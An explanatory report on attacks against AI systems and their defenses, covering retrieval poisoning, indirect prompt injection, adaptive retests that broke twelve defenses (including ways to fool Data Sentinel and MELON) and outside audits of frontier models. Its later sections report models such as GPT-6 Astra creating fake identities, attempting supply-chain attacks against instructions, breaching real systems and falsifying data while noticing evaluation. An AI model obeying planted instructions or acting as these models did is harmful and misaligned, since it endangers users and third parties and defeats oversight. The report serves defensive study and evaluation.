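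To get a passage retrieved, an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever puts the question in front of the passage, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can instead use gradients to choose words that make the whole text as similar to the question as possible. Zou and colleagues call these settings black-box and white-box, although the attacker has no access to the language model in either.

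They planted five texts for each of 100 questions and set the retriever to return five texts. The table shows how often PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer.

| Source of the questions | Texts in the collection | Retriever unknown | Retriever known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 90% |
| All three, using a larger copy of Wikipedia | 21 million | 94–100% | 91–97% |

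The size of the collection made little difference because the model receives only the five closest texts, and millions of pages about other subjects don't displace the planted ones.

Knowing the retriever helped the attacker get planted texts retrieved, but it did not make the attack succeed more often. On MS MARCO, the share of planted texts among the five retrieved rose from 89% to 94%, yet the success rate fell by one percentage point. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimized words slightly distorted the meaning of the text, and that repeating the question had made the model more likely to give the attacker's answer.

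Each part of the text was much weaker alone. On Natural Questions, planting just the question filled all five places but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Planting just the false passage filled 48% of the places and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time.

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted ones. These are the success rates for an attacker who doesn't know the retriever:

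| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One false text retrieved alongside four ordinary ones determined the model's answer about half the time. The rates in this table apply only when the retriever has already found the planted texts, so an attacker who plants only one should expect a somewhat lower success rate.

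Zou and colleagues also counted any reply that contained the wrong answer as a success, so some successes were less impressive than they look. In one of these replies, GPT-4 said the false claim was true in an alternate universe and then gave the correct answer. When people judged GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

An attacker rarely knows exactly how someone will phrase a question. Zou and colleagues indirectly tested how much this matters when they tried rewording each question before the search as a defense. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Knowing the exact wording therefore helped, but the attack still usually succeeded without it.

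### Tougher collections and unknown questions

The attacker's ignorance of the competing documents matters more. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks on the usual collections, with and without extra texts containing the correct answers. On the ordinary Natural Questions collection, the PoisonedRAG attack that doesn't use the retriever's weights succeeded 62% of the time, well below the original 97%. The extra texts reduced its success rate to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA.

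The extra texts took places that the planted ones would otherwise have filled, and the retrieval score for Natural Questions fell from 0.96 to 0.48. This can't be the whole explanation, since Zou and colleagues had succeeded about half the time with a single planted text among five. The other texts in their collections may often have lacked the answer, leaving nothing to contradict the false claim. The two studies also judged answers differently, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable.

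The best result on the tougher collections was 50% on Natural Questions and 47% on HotpotQA, from a version of CorruptRAG. This attack, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), was designed to need only one planted text per question. A blind attacker can't tell which kind of collection they face, but could guess that it has many correct texts to counter a false claim about a famous fact and few to counter one about an obscure fact.

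Ten of the 13 attacks assumed that the attacker knew the question. The other three used the retriever's weights to try to make the system refuse any question containing a chosen phrase. They succeeded 99%, 35% and 0% of the time on the ordinary Natural Questions collection, and 5%, 1% and 0% of the time on the tougher one.

*Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests attackers who prepare for five paraphrases of a question and then face five others, while competing attackers plant their own texts in the same collection. An attack's success without competitors poorly predicted its success against them. Against competitors, one method beat the version of PoisonedRAG that uses the retriever's weights, even though that method's success rate without competition was more than 40% lower.

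Planted instructions, like planted facts, work only if the system retrieves them. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that systems rarely retrieved ordinary injections in response to natural questions, and that earlier studies had often skipped the retrieval step. Their attack, much like PoisonedRAG, splits the text into a fragment written to be retrieved and a fragment containing the instructions. They report that it worked on realistic collections without access to the system's internals. Low retrieval rates for ordinary injections are therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from attackers who write their text to be retrieved.

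### From one target to a hundred

Suppose an attacker emails someone whose assistant has a 0.6 chance of retrieving the message and, if it does, a 0.5 chance of obeying it. The numbers are invented. The attack succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

An attacker who will settle for any victim doesn't need a high success rate. If the attacker emails 100 people, and each attempt independently has a 0.3 chance of success, about 30 should succeed. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten quadrillion. Even if the chance per target were only 0.03, at least one of the 100 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time.

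Independence is a strong assumption, because the targets may all use the same product. Suppose instead that the 0.5 comes from the provider's filter, which has an even chance of recognizing this email. If it does, it blocks all 100 copies. If it doesn't, every assistant that retrieves the email obeys. Each target still has a 0.3 chance of falling victim, and the attacker still expects 30 successes. But there is now a 50% chance of no successes, and sending the same email to 10,000 people wouldn't change that, so the attacker would have to write a different one.

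A single update can also stop an attack on every target. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected all customers at once, so one person who reports a suspicious email can end an attack on thousands of others. If one person's assistant retrieves the attacker's text, their colleagues' assistants may also be more likely to, since colleagues tend to ask about the same things in the same week.

The second number in the multiplication must be the chance that the assistant obeys an email it has retrieved. An attacker who fills an email with likely search terms may make it more likely to be retrieved but less likely to be obeyed, as the optimized words in PoisonedRAG may have done.

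### What injection benchmarks tell the attacker

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models. The assumed attacker knows neither the user's private data nor the earlier conversation, and wants one planted text that works on many users. In the tests, Gemini has functions for reading and sending emails or for reading and changing calendar events. The planted text is meant to make Gemini send out a secret from the conversation, such as a passport number.

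The researchers wrote 2,000 conversations for each scenario, all with different secrets, and measured success on conversations the attacker had not used for practice. But the user's request was the same each time, such as summarizing the last email, and the planted text always reached the model. Shi and colleagues call this a worst case. If a real assistant retrieved the text only 60% of the time, an attack that succeeded 53.6% of the time in the test would succeed about 32% of the time.

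The attacker also got repeated feedback while preparing the text. One method, a tree search, had a model write many variants and kept the most promising, using only Gemini's replies as feedback. The other two also used the probability that Gemini would make the function call the attacker wanted. One of them had a second model suggest improvements, and the other added random tokens and kept those that helped. The table shows the success rate of the best text each method found for stealing a passport number. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind, using the email function but not the calendar one.

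| Method and function | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Tree search, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Second model's suggestions, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Second model's suggestions, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Random tokens, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The tree search did best although it had the least information. It took 2,160 queries to find its best text for each function on Gemini 2.5, and an attacker could not send that many test messages through a stranger's inbox. They could rehearse on their own account, so this much feedback is plausible for a widely available model, but much less so for an application that a company uses only internally. The tests also left out the safeguards that surround the public version of Gemini.

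One of the Gemini tests comes closer to an attacker without feedback. Shi and colleagues took texts they had optimized against Gemini 2.0 and used them on Gemini 2.5, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They warn defenders that the low figure made the new model look safer than it was against an attacker who could adapt. For an attacker who prepared texts on an earlier model and gets no feedback on the current one, 18% may be the more realistic estimate, at least if the text always reaches the model.

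Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, vary what the attacker knows about the user's task. They use AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles work such as email, bank payments and travel bookings. One attacker knows the exact task and details such as file names. The other knows only the general kind of work and prepares a single text using sample tasks. Both know the agent's tools and prompt templates.

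The attacker who didn't know the task did at least as well as the one who did. Hofer and colleagues point out that most of what an attack needs, such as the format for calling a tool, is already in the agent's prompt. The planted text can tell the model to use that information without including it. An attacker may therefore lose little by not seeing the request, as long as the agent reads the planted text.

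Access to the model mattered more. Texts optimized on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, while a tree search that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time. Hofer and colleagues also report a 30% chance of at least one success in four attempts. If each attempt succeeded 5% of the time, that chance would be at most 20%, so the two figures must measure different things.

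Knowing the user's name helped the attacker a little. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), an attack that addressed "the user" succeeded 12.7% of the time. Using the correct name raised this to 15.8%, and using a wrong name lowered it to 11.1%. An attacker who sends an email usually knows the recipient's name, but one who edits a public web page has to guess it or leave it out.

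Other studies give the attacker different information, so their success rates are hard to compare. The attacker in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) sees the user's instruction and can learn from earlier attacks, but gets one try at each test case. In *TopicAttack* (2025), the attacker knows neither the model nor the instruction, but knows the document that will carry the planted text.

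*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) comes closest to assuming a blind attacker. A seller, for example, can plant text only in the places that sellers normally control, and must do so before the agent starts work. The attacker doesn't know the exact task or see the agent's reasoning, but can foresee which decisions their text might influence. They try to change one of those decisions, such as which action the agent takes, without giving it a new task. Because the attacker can't ensure that the agent will reach the targeted decision, the researchers pair every attack with a task that leads there. The benchmark therefore measures what happens once the agent reaches that decision, not how often a real user's request would lead to it.

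## Twelve language-model defenses retested in 2025

Researchers who propose defenses for language models have mostly tested them with static attacks, meaning published lists of malicious prompts or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defense. Many image-classifier defenses had done well in similar tests and later failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve language-model defenses with methods chosen for each one. They got past all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

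### What the attackers knew and could do

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to the target model. A white-box attacker has full access, including to the model's internal states. At one of the two black-box levels, the attacker sees the logit of every possible token, and at the other, only the finished text.

"The Attacker Moves Second" also assumes that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because it tests whether each defense works, not how much computing it takes to break. Ciphers rely on limits to computing power too, but breaking a good one would take more than anyone has. The paper doesn't count a defense as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

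All their attacks repeat the same loop of proposing texts, scoring them, keeping the best and using those to propose more. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the weights to choose which tokens to swap, as in the 2023 suffix search by Zou and colleagues.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The model makes five attempts in a row at each example, seeing the target's reply and a score after each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.
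- Search uses a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier texts. Another model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the attacker gets up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

The three levels of access leave out what the attacker knows about the defense. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defense's paper, while the contest organizers didn't tell entrants that there might be a defense.

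### Claimed and measured success rates

Prompting defenses change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The static attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, had success rates as low as 1% against both. The search attack raised them above 95%. One successful method presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and repeating the user's request does not counter that. A third defense, RPO, adds automatically optimized wording to the prompt to stop jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

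Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time against two other training defenses, StruQ and Circuit Breakers. MetaSecAlign did make the search attack harder, raising the median number of queries in a successful search to 37, from 14 on the original Llama model.

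Filtering defenses use a separate classifier to screen the model's inputs or outputs. The search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless messages.

Nasr and colleagues warn that these rates can't be compared across defenses, because they followed each defense's own test procedure and picked the attack they expected to work best. The next table is a little more uniform because every row uses the search attack on AgentDojo, but that attack may still be better suited to work against some defenses than others. MELON is one of the secret-knowledge defenses. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed with each defense in place.

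| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
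| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense added to that model would have appeared to stop it completely. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it also cut the share of tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep this advantage if its developers adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms.

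The defenses protected GPT-5 Mini better, where Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome this protection too, but did not test it.

### Data Sentinel's hidden key

Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker doesn't know. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) passes each incoming document to a second model, the detector, along with an instruction to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows. The document counts as clean if the detector returns the key; otherwise, the detector has presumably followed instructions hidden in the document. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the detector to be unusually easy to hijack, so that it would be more likely to follow such instructions.

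Data Sentinel's designers assumed an attacker who knows nearly everything, including the weights of both models and the wording of the detector's instruction. Only the key is secret, which they compare to the standard assumption in cryptography, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. In their tests, Data Sentinel missed at most 7% of planted texts and raised almost no false alarms.

An attacker can evade Data Sentinel without knowing the key, by making the detector repeat it. Guessing the key would be hard, because a string of seven random capital letters has about eight billion possible values. A program that uses a cipher key doesn't treat the messages it processes as instructions, whereas Data Sentinel's detector has the key and the attacker's text in the same prompt, and the defense works only if the detector follows instructions in that text.

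Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, exploited this a few months before the larger retest. Their attacker could query both models and knew the wording of the detector's instruction, but had neither the key nor the weights. The planted text told the model to repeat the key if the prompt asked for one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detector therefore returned the key, and the application's own model carried out the task.

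This worked on the detector for 94% of 500 random keys, on average. In tests of the complete attack, Data Sentinel caught 1% to 13% of the planted texts for six of the seven kinds of attacker's task. It caught 54% for the other kind, summarization, which Liu and colleagues had used to train the detector.

Choudhary and colleagues explain why the fine-tuning backfired. The detector can miss an attack in two ways, so the share it misses is

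ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the chance that it ignores the planted text and returns the key as asked, and ε₂ is the chance that it follows the planted text and the result is the key. An ordinary planted text doesn't mention the key, so only ε₁ counts. Suppose an ordinary model ignores planted text 20% of the time and obeys it 70% of the time. It misses 20% of ordinary attacks and 90% of those that ask for the key. If fine-tuning changes these chances to 2% and 95%, the detector misses only 2% of ordinary attacks but 97% of the others. The numbers are invented, but the measured results had the same pattern. Fine-tuning improved detection of existing attacks by about one percentage point and made it up to 88% worse on the new one.

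Nasr and colleagues broke Data Sentinel in a different way. They had the application judge whether a text was positive or negative, while the attacker tried to make it check for spam instead, or the reverse. They used reinforcement learning and rewarded the attacker partly for making the detector likely to output the key. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do this privately using their own keys. The attacker did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved quickly. It got past the detector in every case, and the application did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

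One successful text made the user's task a step in the attacker's by telling the model to judge the mood of the message and use the answer to decide whether it was spam. Liu and colleagues had acknowledged that Data Sentinel works less well when the attacker's task is the same as the user's, because the planted text then doesn't have to change what the model is doing. Combining the two tasks comes close to that case.

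### MELON's hidden prompt

*MELON* (2025) describes a defense for agents that use tools. The agent runs once normally and then again on the same tool outputs, with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarizing them. MELON records the second run's tool calls and compares them with those of the first. An agent asked only for a summary has no reason to send an email, so if both runs try to send the same email, the instruction must have come from the tool outputs, and MELON flags an injection.

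The secret part of MELON is its neutral request. In the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the code. Without that information, the search sometimes found, by chance, texts that triggered the attacker's action only in the first run, probably because many effective injections are tied to the user's request. For example, a text claiming that an email is necessary to answer a certain question has little effect when nobody has asked that question.

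The 19 points measure the value of keeping the whole defense secret, and the wording of the neutral request probably accounts for little of that. Once the attacking model knew how MELON worked, it quickly made the planted text conditional. One example called for the attacker's action if the task was to list an event's participants, and for a different action otherwise. That text would work with almost any neutral request, so changing the request regularly would not help much. The attacker must still guess what the user will ask, which is harder for a blind attacker.

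Anyone who reads the paper can learn the design, and contestants managed without it. They produced 69 successful injections against MELON.

### Why weights help less with text

Access to the weights usually makes image models much easier to attack. For text, Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods "still unreliable" and recommend attacks that work directly on the words. They used a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defenses, RPO, where it did slightly worse than reinforcement learning.

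A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, which text doesn't allow. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how to adjust those numbers, but the attacker can only jump to the numbers of another real token. Suppose the attacker's loss, which should be as low as possible, is

5 − 2x + 3x²

where the current token is at x = 0 and the closest alternative is at x = 1. The slope at zero is −2, so the gradient predicts that the swap will lower the loss from 5 to 3. A step of 0.1 would lower it to 4.83, but no token is there. The swap actually raises the loss to 6.

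Attackers compensate by trying many swaps. The 2023 suffix search tests 256,000 to produce about 20 tokens. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient's suggestions in this kind of search with random tokens and changed nothing else, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, compared with about 25% with the gradient. Both versions still measured how well each candidate worked, so that numerical feedback may have been useful even though the gradient wasn't.

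Hofer and colleagues also compared the gradient search with a tree search that used only the model's replies. The tree search succeeded 45.2% of the time, while the gradient search reached 24.1% and took more than twice as long on each task. They ran the gradient search on small models with a limited budget, so a better algorithm might narrow the gap. An attacker who has the weights can still make unlimited private attempts with any method.

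### People with less information did better

In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the search attack faced the same defense and model. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them after 800 queries. The contestants did better even though the usual ranking would make them the weaker attackers, since they had not been told about the defenses or the real names of the models. But they could see the user's task, the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and whether each attempt had succeeded.

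The contestants also had more chances to succeed, because hundreds of people tried many of the scenarios and one success was enough, while the search ran only once on each. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve the search considerably.

Individual attempts could also succeed very rarely. The published share of successful submissions is 0.0% for three of the defended setups, either because contestants needed thousands of submissions or because those figures use the contest's stricter rule, which also required the agent to finish the user's task.

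### Do real attackers have these advantages?

The search attack needed less computing power than the attacker was assumed to have, which weakens the objection that few attackers have so much. Counting only the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defense, and most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200. Reinforcement learning needed more, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each example.

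The feedback the attacks received is harder to defend as realistic. In the tests of filters, the search attack received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. It also wrote a separate text for each scenario, and the user's request within a scenario never changed. A blind attacker has none of these advantages, and one who rehearses on their own account may not see the filter's score. The 2025 results therefore show that these defenses can fail against a well-informed attacker, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one part of a defense because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

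Some developers of newer defenses run adaptive tests themselves. In *AttriGuard* (2026), the attacker can't see inside the model but gets 200 attempts per case, a description of the defense, and a summary of its visible behavior, such as which tool calls it blocked. This is closer to what a customer might know. But developers who choose the attack on their own defense still have an interest in the result.

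### Retests and new designs in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) covers seven of the twelve defenses, including Data Sentinel and MELON. Its adaptive attackers saw only the outcome of each attempt and revised their texts in response. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate, averaged across the defenses, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the increase was 11.5 percentage points. Both increases are much smaller than in the 2025 study, but the models and attacks also differed.

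Later in the year, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that the newest Gemini models had become hard for people to attack. Attacks collected in a public contest worked on them less than 1% of the time. The researchers replaced the single attacking model with 16 agents that shared notes and had 320 attempts between them. They tested 100 scenarios with Google's protections outside the model switched off.

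Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the full attack in 66% of scenarios and the first 150 attempts in 87%. Three leading open-weight models resisted in 1% of scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker in these tests. Weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against it within 150 attempts, so a test with last year's attacker could have made it look invulnerable.

When a weaker Gemini model attacking Gemini 4 Argon could read Argon's reasoning, the share of scenarios that Argon resisted for 150 attempts fell from 100% to 92%. Saving strategies between scenarios had a much larger effect in another test, where Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash resisted 35% of scenarios when Argon started each one with no stored strategies, and 5% when Argon could save what had worked before.

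The attacker's goal in these tests was usually a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model follows planted instructions, separately from whether it recognizes danger. The rates therefore don't measure how often the models would do something harmful. The researchers conclude that defenders should probably not rely only on strengthening the model.

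Some defenses put the protection in the system around the model. In plan-then-execute designs such as CaMeL, the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction can't add a tool call to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their retest because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They caution that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. For example, an assistant can't plan every step in advance if the user asks it to do whatever the latest email requests.

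These defenses may also have weaknesses that static attacks don't reveal. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes their developers for testing them against fixed benchmarks, as earlier developers did, and calls confidence in them premature. Progent, which controls an agent's actions from outside the model, is a partial exception because its developers published their own analysis of adaptive attacks.

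## What outside testers of frontier models are allowed to see and do

Nasr and colleagues could run the defenses they attacked, but outside testers need the developer's permission even to send a question to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) before its release. Between 2024 and 2026, developers gave outside testers very different combinations of information, queries and control.

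### The case against black-box audits

In January 2024, outside audits of leading commercial models consisted mostly of sending inputs and reading outputs, according to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that auditors also need other kinds of access:

- Weights and activations (the numbers a model computes internally) let an auditor look for evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose the worry is that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Queries can only fail to turn up an example. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on it.
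- Gradients speed up the search for inputs that make the model fail. They also find strings of unreadable text that a person would be very unlikely to try.
- Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Earlier studies had found that a small number of harmful examples could undo nearly all of that training.
- Documentation, code and training data tell the auditor where to look. Developers may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an auditor without them has to start again.

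Casper and colleagues call the last of these "outside-the-box" access and keep it separate from white-box access, whereas NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who also knows the training data.

The argument about gradients has held up least well. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, a search that used only the model's replies beat a gradient search. Casper and colleagues had already acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, and they valued gradient attacks partly for finding different failures. The arguments for fine-tuning and documentation don't depend on gradients.

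A black-box auditor can't test a model separately from its filters. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden attack in 30% of runs, and a filter stops 95% of the attempts. The auditor sees an attack in 1.5% of runs, the same rate as for a model that has no filter and attempts the attack 1.5% of the time. The difference would matter as soon as someone found a way past the filter. An auditor who can switch the filter off could tell the two systems apart in a few dozen runs, without access to the weights.

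*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box tests show how a system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so it is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues propose.

### Leaks and cost

The main objection to deeper access is that an auditor could leak the weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on the model but not copy its parameters. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Contracts could bind them to secrecy, as they do financial auditors. Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk to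 about the same level as the risk from employees, since competitors regularly try to hire a developer's researchers.

The interface is hard to design because withholding the weights doesn't always protect them. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor might be able to reconstruct parameters from the products of weights and activations. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of OpenAI models from logits, which are products of this kind. Developers would therefore need a way to object to particular requests, and someone would have to settle the disputes.

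Working on site costs more than working remotely, but other industries accept the expense. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Deeper access can save money, because auditors who have the developer's code don't have to rebuild it.

### Three tests of GPT-6 Astra

Several outside groups tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026. The table shows what three of them could see and do, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and, for the first group, also *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Apollo Research studies deception by AI systems, and SecureBio is a nonprofit concerned with biological risks. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

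| Tester | What they knew beyond the replies | What they could query | What they could alter | What they were told about safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | The chain of thought, and details of earlier incidents | A pre-release version | The task instructions and the whole simulated environment | What the cyber classifiers were designed to block; the classifiers were off |
| Apollo Research | The chain of thought, on two of three days | A near-final version, with a high query limit | The prompts and test scenarios | Not stated in OpenAI's summary of the test |
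| SecureBio | Not stated in OpenAI's summary | A pre-release version, one that doesn't refuse biology requests, and two with safeguards | Which version to test | That the classifiers were off for tests of ability |

AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside a cybersecurity exercise, for example by tampering with software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). The exercise was difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system.

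GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of its runs ended in a finished supply-chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol got that far in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI's system card gives 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% presumably count different sets of runs or different behavior. AISI found that the behavior depended heavily on the wording of the instructions because it could rewrite them, and it could not have learned this by reading the weights.

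In this test, the tester plays a customer with a legitimate task, and the danger comes from the model, not from a human attacker. The closest real case is a developer running its own security evaluation, as OpenAI was doing in July when its agents broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test doesn't represent ordinary customers, whose requests pass through the classifiers, or criminals who ask the model for help with an attack.

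The simulation also limits what the test can show. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognized a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But models from other developers had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated, so such reasoning is not much reassurance.

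AISI had good reason to avoid real systems, because agents in an evaluation it ran that summer had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. To match the conditions of a capable human attacker, AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off the classifiers. It reports that on July 28 its monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

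Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of samples had a chain of thought in which Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated. For this reason, and because the testing period was short, Apollo doesn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra's awareness of being evaluated with that of the older GPT-5.5. The test resembles a company's use of the model as a research assistant, but Apollo's view of the reasoning was closer to that of the developer's own monitoring staff.

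SecureBio measured the ability of the version of Astra that doesn't refuse requests. On a task that involved rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test represents an attacker who has removed the safeguards completely, such as a thief who has the weights and has trained away the refusals. It would underestimate what a thief could do after also training the model on new biological data, and it probably overestimates what a user with one unreliable jailbreak could do. The two versions with safeguards are closer to what most users face.

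AISI again tested models with their safeguards off for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026. The target was a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

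### Who knows what, and who can do what

These tests show that a tester can have an important ability, such as switching off a filter, without knowing the weights. Real attackers have different combinations of abilities and knowledge.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can read all its weights and retrain it in private. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it might not survive fine-tuning. Retraining changes only the downloader's copy and doesn't reveal the filters that a company has put around its hosted version.

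An employee may know exactly how a filter works but be unable to test it without being observed. OpenAI monitors all internal use of Astra that involves tools, including the model's chain of thought, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. The system checks for misbehavior by the model, but an employee who used such a session to look for gaps in a filter would probably still leave a record.

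A customer can send as many queries as the account allows without knowing anything about the model or the filter. The provider may also be monitoring the customer and can close the account.

Suppose a company's filter misses one in 200 rewordings of a forbidden request. A customer who tries rewordings at random needs about 200 attempts on average, and the filter flags nearly all of them. An employee who has read the filter's rules might write a successful request on the first try, but it would be recorded under their name. Someone with an open-weight model avoids the filter but gets the answer from a weaker model. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

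A test with the filter off is a poor guide to the customer's chances, because it leaves out the 199 failures. It is a better guide to the risk from the employee, and to what the downloader might be able to do in several months.

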